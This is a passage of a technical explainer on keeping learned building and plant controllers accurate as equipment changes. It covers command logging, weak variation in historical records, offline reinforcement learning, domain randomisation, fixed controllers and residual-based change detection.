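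Lost commands can also corrupt the data a controller learns from. If a network fault stops a new setpoint from reaching the thermostat, a controller that does not learn only loses some control for a while. One that learns may also log the command as executed. Its records then show that it raised the setpoint by two degrees and the house did not get warmer, and training on those records makes its model less accurate.

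If one command in ten disappears at random, the average recorded effect of a command shrinks by roughly 10%. But real faults tend to cluster. In the Indiana house, five failures of the network interface or the measuring equipment stopped the learned controller for about seven days in total. Its daily update used the latest 24 hourly records, so an unnoticed six-hour fault could have spoiled a quarter of them. BCOOLER retrained on all the data it had collected, so the same fault would have affected it very little, but the false records would have stayed in its data permanently.

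Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat after sending a command, and letting the controller learn from the record only if the setpoint matches the one sent. The comparison has to use the rounded value, or nearly every record would fail. A second reading at the end of the hour would also catch manual changes by an occupant. The recommendation comes from practical experience, and the researchers do not report how much lost commands harmed their controller or how much of that harm the check would have prevented.

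### What to log

Reading the setpoint back confirms that the thermostat accepted it, but the heat pump may still not do what the setpoint implies. A useful log therefore keeps several versions of each action:

- the action that the controller requested
- the command that the building's software accepted, after its checks, limits and rounding
- what the equipment then did, such as the setpoint in force at each moment and the compressor's power
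- the version of every program along the way, including firmware and loop settings
- the time of each of these events, and of each sensor reading

A log of requests alone can be badly misleading. BCOOLER's log would include many actions that never took place, because it began sending recommendations to each plant before an operator had flipped the switch that made the plant carry them out. It also sent all 12 actions at every step, including those that had no effect in the plant's current operating mode.

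Timestamps are needed to detect delays and old readings. For example, when a measurement was missing from the current five-minute window, BCOOLER's software could fill the gap with an earlier one, which might date from before the last command took effect.

If engineers have logged the executed command, they can often keep data they would otherwise have to throw away. If the controller asked for 47°F and the setpoint stayed at 44°F, the data are still a valid example of what the plant does at 44°F. Comma.ai's public driving dataset, *comma steering control*, follows this approach. It includes each steering command before and after the software's rate limits, along with the firmware version of the car's steering system. Comma.ai recommends the limited command as the input for models.

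A model fitted to executed commands can also remain usable after a software update. A new rate limit, for example, does not change $f$, and the programmers who wrote it can calculate which setpoints the software will produce for each candidate action. They can give those setpoints to the old model without waiting for new data. This works for limits, rounding and units, but not for delays and loop settings, whose effects depend on the machinery as well as the code, as in the case of the falling robots. Engineers have to measure those effects again after the update, and they can use the version number in the log to find where the new data begin.

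## Why are past plant records not enough?

A controller fitted to accurate plant records can still choose bad actions. The old control program may have varied its actions too little for the records to show their effects, and the plant may have changed since then. New data could correct both problems but arrive slowly.

### Actions that hardly varied

The rule-based programs at the two chiller plants were deterministic, and many of their actions kept the same value throughout the log. Luo and colleagues fitted networks to these records and got low prediction errors. But when they changed only the action inputs, the predictions often stayed the same, because the networks were predicting from the plant's condition alone. This made the networks useless to BCOOLER, which chose actions by comparing their predicted effects.

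A little algebra shows how a model can fit so well and know so little. Let $y$ be a plant's power in kW, $s$ its cooling load in tons and $a$ the speed of a pump in per cent, and suppose that

$y = \alpha s + \beta a$

The old program always sets the pump speed in proportion to the load, so $a = ks$ in every record. Substituting gives

$y = (\alpha + \beta k)s$

The records determine the sum $\alpha + \beta k$, but not $\alpha$ or $\beta$ separately. Any pair of values that gives the right sum fits the records equally well, including one with $\beta = 0$, meaning the pump has no effect.

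In an invented example, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$ and $k = 0.1$, so $\alpha + \beta k = 0.7$. At a load of 400 tons, the old program always ran the pump at 40%. The table compares the true plant with two models that fit its records perfectly.

| | Power at 30% speed | Power at 40% (logged) | Power at 50% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True plant, $0.5s + 2a$ | 260 kW | 280 kW | 300 kW |
| Model with $\beta = 0$, $0.7s$ | 280 kW | 280 kW | 280 kW |
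| Model with $\beta = -2$, $0.9s - 2a$ | 300 kW | 280 kW | 260 kW |

The model with $\beta = 0$ gives a controller no basis for choosing one pump speed over another. The model with $\beta = -2$ is worse, because a controller using it would speed up the pump to save energy but waste energy instead. A longer log of the same kind would not help. A log in which the pump speed never changed would not help either, because the pump's effect could not be separated from the model's constant term.

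What these records lack is *excitation*, variation in the actions that is large enough, and independent enough of the plant's condition, to reveal their effects. Suppose the old program had added a small random amount to each pump speed. The uncertainty in the estimate of $\beta$ would then be roughly

$\sigma / (v\sqrt{n})$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in the power data, $v$ is the typical size of the random changes and $n$ is the number of records. If the changes are half as large, the same precision takes four times as many records. If there are none, no number of records is enough.

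### Training on exploration data only

Prediction error could not reveal the fault in BCOOLER's networks, so Luo and colleagues tested each network against a few dozen relationships they knew to be true. Some came from the old logs, because a few actions had varied. For example, at a load of about 200 tons, running two chillers took more power than running one in similar weather, but at 800 tons it took less. The tests changed one action at a time and compared the network's response with the known one. The average score became the main criterion for deploying a new network. Using fewer inputs improved the score, and the team accepted that it sometimes increased the prediction error.

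The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected total energy use, which mattered because those pumps use a lot of power. The team then trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though there were about ten times as many records from the rule-based program.

Luo and colleagues suspect that actions and conditions were too closely correlated in the old records for a network to separate their effects. The records' age may also have mattered. About ten in eleven records in a combined dataset would have come from the old program, many from before the experiment began, and they would have obscured any evidence of how the plant had changed since. The team did not separately test the effect of excluding the old records, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from using more varied data and how much from using newer data.

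### Three hours of exploration against a week of logs

Google had already compared the two kinds of data on a working server floor. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for several dozen units that blow water-cooled air towards the servers. The controller set each unit's fan speed and water valve using a linear model of temperatures and air pressures, with 30-second time steps. The researchers fitted the same kind of model to three datasets and used each version to control the cooling for about a day.

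| Training data | Average cost of fan power and water |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random changes to fans and valves, within safe limits | 110.2 |
| A week of logs from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours in which the controller always took the action its current model rated best | 140.4 |

The logs held 56 times as much data as the exploration, yet cooling with the model fitted to them cost 7% more. By the formula above, 56 times as many records make up for random changes about 7.5 times smaller, so the independent variation in the logs was probably smaller still. Lazic and colleagues plausibly attribute the model's worse result to the existing controllers, which kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. A model fitted to their logs could learn that fixed relationship instead of the effects of the valves and fans.

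The comparison is rough because the costs in the table cover only the periods when temperatures and pressures were close to their targets. Over all periods, the averages for exploration and logs were almost the same (115.9 and 116.6), although the controller based on logs missed its targets more often. One day per controller is also very little data. Still, the model trained on exploration was cheaper in all four combinations of water temperature and server load that the researchers compared.

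The data behind the 140.4 in the table were as recent as the exploration data, covered the same length of time, and contained a wider range of actions than the logs. But the controller had chosen each action because its model predicted it would work best, never to learn what the action would do, and without deliberate variation the fresh data did not help.

However, collecting data varied enough to fit a new model may mean disturbing a plant considerably, or even disconnecting it for a while, according to *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026). It made sense for the old chiller program to keep its actions steady, since its job was to cool buildings.

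### Records of an earlier plant

Even if the old controller had explored thoroughly, its records would describe the plant as it was at the time. An old record describes today's plant only if the state of the tubes, the calibration of the sensors and the version of the software that executes commands all match. Suppose a crew cleaned a plant's tubes in March, a technician recalibrated its thermometers in June and its software changed in September. By December, the owner has a year of records, but only the last three months reflect all three changes, and they include no summer.

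In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) tested how quickly records go out of date at a drinking-water treatment plant. The plant takes river water, adds chemicals that make the dirt clump together, and draws the water through a membrane filter. Its 480 sensors report every second. The river changes with the seasons, sensors get dirty until operators clean them, and the filter goes through regular cleaning cycles.

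The researchers trained neural networks to predict a weighted sum of a sensor's future readings, in which the nearest readings counted most. They froze one version after training and let another adjust its weights after each new observation. The frozen version predicted well when it was trained on four days of data and tested on the following day, but little about the plant or the river would have changed overnight.

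In a longer test, the researchers trained the networks on data from 1 to 23 November. They used the next 7 days to choose how fast the updating version should learn, then compared it with the frozen version on the 7 days after that. They kept one reading every 10 seconds, and the networks predicted roughly 17 minutes ahead. Both versions' predictions of incoming water temperature and filter pressure started far from the correct values. The updating version's predictions moved close to those values and stayed there for the rest of the week, while the frozen version's remained wrong.

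Janjua and colleagues show this in plots of two sensors and give no overall error figure, so the size of the benefit is unclear. They also replayed recorded data rather than using the predictions to run the plant. Predicting is easier than controlling. The updating network only had to follow where a reading was going under the plant's usual operation, which it could do without learning what a different chemical dose would do. Its success therefore doesn't show whether updating can make up for missing excitation.

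It also had far more new data than a chiller plant would supply. One reading every 10 seconds gives about 60,000 in a week, compared with about 2,000 at five-minute intervals.

### About 300 new records a day

The managers of the chiller plants expected BCOOLER to match the old program within a few weeks. Three weeks at five-minute intervals yield about 6,000 records, but fewer independent ones. Each prediction covered the next 15 minutes, so consecutive records overlapped, and a day contains only 96 separate periods of that length. BCOOLER deliberately explored only about 14 times a day, and a single day tends to bring only one kind of weather.

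When the plant jumps to a new condition, these few records have to compete with everything the controller has already stored. If it has $N$ days of records from before the jump and $d$ days from after it, the new ones make up a share

$d/(N + d)$

of the training data. After 90 days of records, one new day is $1/91$, or 1.1%. Ten new days are $10/100$, or 10%, so a network that averages old and new records still has 90% of its error.

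| Days since the jump | Share of new data with 30 days of older records | With 90 days | With 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 25% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | 7.6% |
| 90 | 75% | 50% | 20% |

A controller that retrains on all past records adapts more slowly to each successive abrupt change in the equipment, because more old records have accumulated by then. Retraining every hour instead of every day would not change the proportions of old and new records in the training data.

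The shares in the table are averages over all conditions, and a flexible network can do better or worse than these in particular conditions. Suppose a crew cleans the chillers at the end of September, after a summer of logging. Most of the cool-weather records will soon come from the clean plant, so predictions for cool days may improve within a couple of weeks. But until the following summer, all the hot-weather records will still come from the dirty plant. On the first hot day in June, the network may again predict the power that dirty chillers would use, even though they were cleaned eight months earlier.

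Deleting the old records would remove the dilution but leave the controller with 288 records after one day, most of them from similar weather. (How much recent data to keep depends on how fast the plant changes, and some methods can learn from very few.)

### What old records are good for

Starting without records is usually a mistake. At the water plant, networks trained first on past data did significantly better than networks that started from nothing, and the researchers also used the records to help choose how fast the networks should learn. Lazic and colleagues did not train on their historical logs, but used them to decide how far the fans and valves could safely move during exploration.

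Physical knowledge can supply some of what the records lack. In the pump example, the log gives only $\alpha + \beta k = 0.7$. If the pump's power meter shows that each extra per cent of speed uses 2 kW more, and the pump affects nothing else, then $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.7 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, which completes the model. In a real chiller plant, the pump also affects the compressor, so more than one such fact is needed.

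Simulators apply the same idea on a larger scale. Chervonyi and colleagues built one for cooling plants from the equations of heat transfer and fluid flow, then set the constants and checked the results with records from a large commercial plant in the United States. Their chiller equation has only four constants to fit, and their pump equation has the rule that power rises with the cube of speed built in. The simulator reproduced the fact that running two chillers becomes cheaper than running one at higher loads. It was slow, taking about 10 seconds to compute each five-minute step, or 48 minutes for a simulated day. Its constants also describe the machines as they were when the records were made, so it becomes less accurate as the equipment changes. Chervonyi and colleagues had not yet tested whether a controller trained in the simulator would work on a real plant.

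Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a similar combination for choosing airflow setpoints. Meta trains the policy on data from thousands of sensors and on simulated data for conditions its buildings have not yet experienced.

Old records can also show how large past jumps were. If a log spans two cleanings, engineers can measure how much each one reduced the power and replay the data to see how quickly a prediction model would have adjusted. Records from a period of good operation can also serve as a standard. Mallick and colleagues use such records in a simulated heating network, where the controller starts adapting only when its performance moves too far from that of the good period.

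### Learning a policy from records alone

*Offline reinforcement learning* aims to learn a complete policy from records, with no trials on the plant. *HOFLON* (2025), which presents a method for industrial start-ups and product changeovers, describes the main difficulty as estimating the value of combinations of conditions and actions that never occurred in the data. A policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick the actions whose values are most overestimated. A controller learning on a live plant would try such an action and correct its estimate from the result, but one learning only from records gets no new results to correct it with.

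Most methods therefore keep the policy close to the logged actions, or lower the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in the log. BCOOLER's penalty for disagreement among its ten networks worked in a similar way. This protection limits how much the controller can improve on the old program, because a policy that takes similar actions will perform similarly. It also makes the quality of the old program's records more important. According to research on buildings cited by Chervonyi and colleagues, the choice of program that produced the records dramatically affects the controllers trained on them.

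Even so, training only on past records has worked on live equipment. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way and run in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The policy set the fan speeds and water valves of up to 11 air-cooling units per room. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the researchers saw no breach of the temperature limits. For the same server load, the units used 14% to 21% less energy than under their standard controllers. In one room, their average power fell from about 24 to 20 kW.

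The comparison periods were often months apart, and the savings cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers that supply them with cold water. In a shorter check, the temperature of that water and the speed of its pumps stayed steady when the policy took over, so the policy probably did not just shift the work to the chillers.

The amount of data does not seem to explain the difference between the server rooms and the chiller plants. Zhan and colleagues had about 180,000 records over 20 months from one server room and 140,000 over 15 months from the other. The chiller plants had less than a year of logs, but at the same five-minute interval that could still be nearly 100,000 records. The server-room records did cover at least one full cycle of the seasons. Zhan and colleagues still describe their data as limited and narrow in coverage, and point out that researchers often use a million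 records for much simpler benchmark tasks.

They made up for the narrow coverage by building physical knowledge into the model. It represented the room as a network of sensors and cooling units, linking those close enough to affect each other. It also had to satisfy a symmetry in time. One part predicted how the room would change in the next step, another worked backwards from the result, and training penalised any mismatch. The policy's training then penalised actions that broke this symmetry and actions far from those in the log.

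Tests on a small installation with 22 servers and 61 days of records suggest that this extra structure mattered. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline method, let the air get too warm, while the researchers' own method kept it within the limit. When they removed the time symmetry, their method saved much less energy.

The old controllers may also have helped. Each cooling unit in the data centre had its own feedback loop, and such loops usually contain an integral term, which depends on past errors. Two moments with the same temperatures can therefore have different valve positions, which gives a model some of the independent variation that a fixed rule never provides. This is an inference from how such loops work, and Zhan and colleagues do not test it. At least some of the fans ran at nearly constant speed for long periods, so their records from those periods contain little variation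 in speed.

Varied records seem to have helped elsewhere. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller for an industrial distillation column that learned first from historical records of manual operation and then from the running column. People rarely follow a rule as strictly as a program does, so these records may contain more variation than records of automatic control. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) reports substantial energy savings, with a tolerable loss of speed, from a controller that sets a processor's power limit. Its training data could come from any policy, and trying different settings is much easier on a processor than on the cooling plant of an occupied building.

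A controller trained on past records can outperform the best runs in them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), HOFLON did so in two case studies, the start-up of a polymerisation reactor and a change of product on a paper machine. The paper still calls the mismatch between logged and new actions a central difficulty.

None of these results shows that a policy trained once on records will keep working after the equipment changes. Zhan and colleagues designed their system so that engineers can collect new data and retrain the policy every few months. Retraining that often could keep up with slow fouling, but if a technician recalibrated a sensor the day after retraining, the policy could keep using the old calibration for months.

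## How much change can a fixed controller withstand?

Leaving a controller alone for months is sometimes the right choice. A *fixed controller* keeps using the same policy to choose actions from its readings after deployment. Engineers can test this policy thoroughly once, and the results hold as long as the plant stays close to the one they tested. The controller doesn't need to explore, and it can't learn something false after deployment, the way the self-updating controller in the Indiana house did about sunshine.

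### What feedback absorbs

Much of a fixed controller's tolerance comes from ordinary feedback. Suppose water leaves a chiller at temperature

$T = L - Ku$

where $L$ is the temperature it would have without cooling, $u$ is the compressor's output in per cent, and $K$ is the number of degrees that each per cent removes. The thermometer reads $T + b$, where $b$ is its error. An integral term keeps changing $u$ until the reading equals the setpoint $r$, so the loop settles at

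$T = r - b$

The result depends on the thermometer's error but not on load or fouling, which act through $L$ and $K$. The table uses invented values: a setpoint of 44°F, with $L$ = 56°F and $K$ = 0.20 before any change.

| Change | Compressor output | Thermometer reading | Actual water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 44°F | 44°F |
| Fouling lowers $K$ to 0.16 | 75% | 44°F | 44°F |
| A hot day raises $L$ to 62°F | 90% | 44°F | 44°F |
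| Fouling and a hot day together | 100% | 46°F | 46°F |
| The thermometer reads 2°F high | 70% | 44°F | 42°F |

On a hot day with fouling, the loop would need 112.5% of the compressor's maximum output, so the compressor stays at its limit and the water stays too warm.

Feedback also needs a measurable error. A thermometer shows that water is 2°F too warm, but no instrument shows that a plant is using 20 kW more than it has to. A fixed controller can therefore hold a temperature through a change in the equipment and still miss the new lowest-power balance between compressor and tower fans.

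Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, divide control this way between a conventional loop and a learned policy. A pumped-storage station stores energy by pumping water uphill, and in their simulation it must draw an agreed average power over each five-minute period. The conventional loop, which has an integral term, meets that commitment by adjusting the guide vanes that regulate the flow. The learned policy changes only the pump's speed, and only within 4 Hz of its rated 50 Hz, so that the conventional loop can compensate for the effect on power.

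In a simulated hour of ordinary operation, the policy kept the pump close to its most efficient speed. Compared with a pump at constant speed, it lowered an index of wear and lost efficiency by 73%, but the average error in meeting the agreed power rose from 0.19 to 0.30 MW. The researchers then varied the efficiency losses by up to 30% in either direction without retraining the policy. In the worst case, the index rose by 24% with or without the policy, while the power error rose by 7% with it and 27% without it. On a more demanding schedule, the index rose by 13% with the policy and 20% without it.

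This apparent robustness comes from a gentle test, which changed how much efficiency the pump loses away from its best speed but not the best speed itself. One of the policy's inputs was the gap between the current speed and the best speed, calculated from a formula that the test did not alter. Wear that shifted the best speed would make that formula wrong. In the ordinary-schedule version of this test, the policy's advantage in the index was only about 20%, compared with 73% in the main results. Kwon and colleagues do not explain the difference.

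### One policy for many plants

*Domain randomisation* prepares a policy for change before deployment. Engineers train it in a simulator that draws new physical parameters for each training run, such as a different mass, friction or sensor error. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's own parameters, $\xi$ for the plant's and $\rho$ for the distribution from which the simulator draws them, training looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

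$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \rho}[J(\theta, \xi)]$

where $J$ is the total reward on one plant. As *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this scores a policy by its average over the whole family of plants. The best policy on average need not be the best on any of them.

Suppose a plant needs 10 litres per second from a pump that delivers all of the requested flow when new and half of it when worn. A policy that cannot distinguish new pumps from worn ones has to request the same flow from both. If the two are equally common in training and the penalty is the squared error in flow, the best request is 12 litres per second, which yields 12 from the new pump and 6 from the worn one. A controller with a flow meter and an integral term would get 10 from either pump, provided the worn one had enough capacity left.

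Limits push the compromise towards the worst case. Suppose the simulated chillers have outlet thermometers that read anywhere from 2°F low to 2°F high, and the policy can't detect the error from its inputs. A thermometer that reads 2°F low leaves the water 2°F warmer than the setpoint, so a heavy penalty for supply water above 45°F will push the policy towards a setpoint of 43°F. This wastes energy on every chiller whose thermometer is correct. If the errors in training range up to 4°F, the setpoint falls to about 41°F.

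Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off in simulated heating. They trained one policy while varying 25 properties of a heated zone and its heat pump, and compared it with a policy trained on a single zone. On that zone, the randomised policy's combined penalty for energy use, discomfort and equipment strain was 8.7% higher. On a zone with different properties, its penalty was 51.4% lower. It was still 46.6% higher there than the penalty for model predictive control with an exact model of the zone, which shows how much a controller can gain from knowing which plant it has.

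Accepting a loss of about 9% now to avoid a far larger one later looks worthwhile for an owner who expects the plant to change. These results are early, though, and come from a short training run and two test zones. The policy also has a memory that lets it infer something about the current plant from recent readings, so the randomised training may not account for all of the benefit.

In robotics, training on varied dynamics can also help, but more variation is not always better. In *GzDRL* (2026), varying a simulated drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% during training lowered the training reward by about 7%, but raised the reward from 440 to 643 in 1,000 trials with varied dynamics. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot's error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s after training on a narrow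 range of variation, 0.20 m/s on a medium range and 0.27 m/s on a wide one. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that a narrow range often helped, while broader ranges lowered performance for several combinations of algorithm and task.

Someone therefore has to choose the training range, which for a plant means forecasting how it will change. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a policy can be expected to work on a new system if the range includes that system's true dynamics. The humanoid results suggest that this is optimistic, since a range that includes the true dynamics can still be too wide to learn well. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that there is no guarantee outside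 the range, and recommends first measuring the real system as accurately as is practical, then randomising only what remains uncertain.

For a chiller, engineers could estimate the range of fouling from past cleanings and the range of thermometer errors from past recalibrations. Software changes are harder to simulate. For example, a simulator's author is unlikely to include an update that confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius, because anyone who anticipated that error would fix it in the software.

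### Giving the policy the condition of the equipment

A policy needs to compromise less if it is given the equipment's condition. In the pump example, such a policy would request 10 litres from the new pump and 20 from the worn one, and get the right flow from both.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, tested this idea on simulated robots with weakened joints. They gave each joint a health value $h$ between 0 and 1 and multiplied its commands by $h$, so a joint at 0.5 carried out half of each command. They trained one policy on healthy robots only, a second on robots with random damage, and a third on the same damage with an estimate of every joint's health as an added input. A separate network estimated joint health from the last ten steps of commands and readings, because a real robot could not measure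 it directly.

| Task with damaged joints | Trained on healthy robots | Trained on random damage | Random damage plus estimated health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on flat ground, reward | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged robot on flat ground, reward | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Arm stacking cubes, success rate | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm opening a drawer, success rate | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

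Training on random damage alone helped surprisingly little, and it slightly reduced performance in cube stacking. The two policies trained on damage used the same algorithm, network size and training budget, so the health estimate probably made most of the difference between them. The estimate also had to cover each joint separately. When the researchers replaced the separate values with one overall score, the policy kept 82% of its full performance, compared with 75% without any health information.

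The tests used the same kind of damage as training, and the damage usually stayed constant throughout a trial. Zhang, Wang and Zuo leave tests on real robots to future work, along with joints that lock, respond late or weaken over time. Their results cover only damaged robots, so they don't show how much performance a healthy robot would lose with a policy trained on damaged ones. Even on damaged robots, the policy trained on healthy robots did at least as well in about 6% to 18% of conditions, depending on the robot.

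A chiller plant could supply similar inputs, such as the temperature difference between the refrigerant and the water leaving the condenser, or the difference between the readings of two thermometers in the same water. The policy's actions could then change with the machine's condition while its weights stayed fixed. The training data would still have to include such conditions, either from a simulator or from records that span several cleanings.

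### Four years on a distillation column

The longest-running example comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. Conventional automation had not managed this, and according to Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, sudden changes in air temperature from rain and snow could upset the column.

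Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning algorithm, FKDPP, took control of the valves at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in stages. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the stages, based on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained a policy in it. Engineers reviewed the policy's actions and retrained it if they could not explain the actions or if the energy saving was unclear. For the next six months, operators checked each recommendation and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the policy controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and automatic safety shut-offs still active.

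It ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Sakura says it has been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, with no problems caused by the model. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the first year, and the raw material varied from day to day. Keiichiro Kobuchi (2025), in *YOKOGAWAのAI技術と省エネルギー*, a set of Yokogawa slides on AI and energy saving, adds that the model did not need changing as dirt built up and was removed during maintenance.

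That would be strong evidence for leaving a policy alone if the policy was the same throughout, but the sources disagree on whether it was. A joint release by the two companies, Yokogawa (2023), states that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications to the plant during a routine shutdown. Yokogawa's case study *"A world's first" is now routine* instead describes a new and more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Yokogawa had modified the model using data from the column. *Refining India 2025* (2025), from the trade magazine PTQ, supports the release, reporting that the model restarted without retraining.

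The accounts can be reconciled in more than one way. The 35-day run ended in late February and the new version started in April, so the release and the case study probably describe the same shutdown. The old model may have restarted unchanged after that shutdown and been replaced by the new version within a few weeks. Alternatively, "the same model" may mean the April version, which would then have continued in use after a later shutdown, although the release mentions only one. The phrase may also refer loosely to successive versions of one design.

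None of the accounts gives a version history, and the customer was already working on another model at the time of the case study. The four years are therefore better evidence about the whole arrangement, including the engineers who revised the model, than about any single policy. The case study supports at most about a year for one version, from April 2022.

The reports of success come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The headline 40% steam saving is relative to manual control and counts only the steam that had been used to hold the liquid level. Readers cannot tell from this figure whether the saving shrank as the column fouled. The policy kept the level within 5% of its target, which operators could check on an instrument, but they could have missed a slow loss of efficiency.

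Yokogawa has since added the method to its main product, the plant control system CENTUM. The company's *Recent News* page lists a release of 17 November 2026 about a new version "with AI Control and AI Estimation". The Japanese announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), confirms that AI functions are standard in the version on sale from 19 November, though its title describes the system slightly more cautiously, as supporting AI control and including AI estimation. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written French summary from Le Fil IA, reports that the policy is still trained with FKDPP on a simulator and that the plant's operator evaluates it before use.

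### Which changes need a new policy

A fixed controller can withstand a change if an accurate sensor measures the resulting error, the equipment has enough capacity left to correct it, and some part of the controller acts on that error. The repair of the chiller's thermometer, which would leave the water 2°F too warm, could meet all three conditions. In the earlier example, daily retraining took 60 days to halve that error. Suppose instead that an integral correction, which requires no learning, compares the supply thermometer with the 45°F limit and removes a quarter of the remaining error every five minutes. The error falls to 1.5°F after the first step and is below 0.5°F after 25 minutes, if the water responds within each step.

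The same correction would compensate for a software update that added a constant to every setpoint. It would not overcome a new cap on setpoints, and a longer delay could make it overcorrect. It also could not compensate for drift in the supply thermometer without a second source of information, such as another thermometer.

Changes that move the cheapest operating point are harder, because they produce no error to correct. Near that point, however, small mistakes cost little. If the best cooling-tower temperature is $a^*$ and the controller uses $a$, the extra power is roughly

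$c(a - a^*)^2$

With an invented $c$ of 1 kW per squared degree, a plant under a fixed controller draws 1 kW more than necessary after a cleaning that moves $a^*$ by 1°F, and 25 kW more after one that moves it by 5°F. For a 500 kW plant, the first increase hardly justifies a new policy, but the second is 5% of the electricity bill. No instrument measures $a^*$ directly, so the owner has to estimate how far it has moved to decide whether to update the policy.

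## How can a change be detected and traced to its source?

Engineers detect changes by comparing a plant's behaviour with the predictions of a model fitted while the plant was working properly. This comparison rarely identifies the cause. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026) sets out a common vocabulary for faults in ventilation systems and separates detecting an abnormality from diagnosing its location, type and severity. Operators of a learned controller need both, because the same rise in power use could mean that the tubes need cleaning or that a thermometer needs recalibrating.

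### Residuals

A *residual* is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicted. If a model expects a plant to draw 480 kW and the meter shows 500 kW, the residual is 20 kW. Whether that is a lot depends on the model's usual error. Engineers therefore collect residuals from a period without faults, using data that the model was not fitted to, and calculate their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each new residual $e_t$ then becomes a score:

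$z_t = (e_t - \mu)/\sigma$

With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 kW, the score here is 1. One such reading is weak evidence of a change, since about one normal reading in six is at least that high, but twenty in a row would be strong evidence.

Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, applied this method to thermometers in simulated ventilation equipment. They trained a separate model to predict each thermometer's reading from other measurements in the same system and from the time of day and year. Their program used the building's equipment labels to choose those measurements. The typical error was 0.13 to 0.99°F for temperatures inside the system. It was 17°F for outdoor air, because indoor measurements are poor predictors of the weather, so the program left that thermometer out.

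The scores separated faulty from normal operation almost perfectly, even for the smallest thermometer error tested. But that error was 2°C (3.6°F), nearly twice the error at BCOOLER's plant. The simulations with faults also used the same standard weather year as the fault-free simulation, so the models were not tested on unfamiliar weather. On a real plant, residuals can grow because the weather or the controller's actions have moved outside the training data, and engineers should rule that out first.

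The monitoring model also has to stay frozen. If it retrained every day, as BCOOLER's networks did, it would gradually learn the fault and its residuals would shrink.

### Adding up small deviations

The simplest alarm sounds when a single score goes beyond 3 in either direction. It catches large jumps quickly but can take hours to notice a small one. The *cumulative-sum test* adds up the evidence from successive readings:

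$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$

The method raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ at every step pulls the sum back towards zero during normal operation. The sum cannot go below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. Engineers usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations. A second sum, with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$, detects downward shifts.

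*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, works through an example with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, in which the true mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading.

| Reading | Score $z_t$ | Sum $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (last before the shift) | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
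| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth reading after the shift, although no single score reaches 3. The sum also gives a rough estimate of the shift's size, $k + S_t/N$, where $N$ is the number of readings since the sum was last zero. Here the estimate is $0.5 + 5.91/11 = 1.04$ standard deviations, which is too low because the sum happened to rise above zero six readings before the shift. For the same reason, the time when the sum rose above zero is only a rough guide to when a change began.

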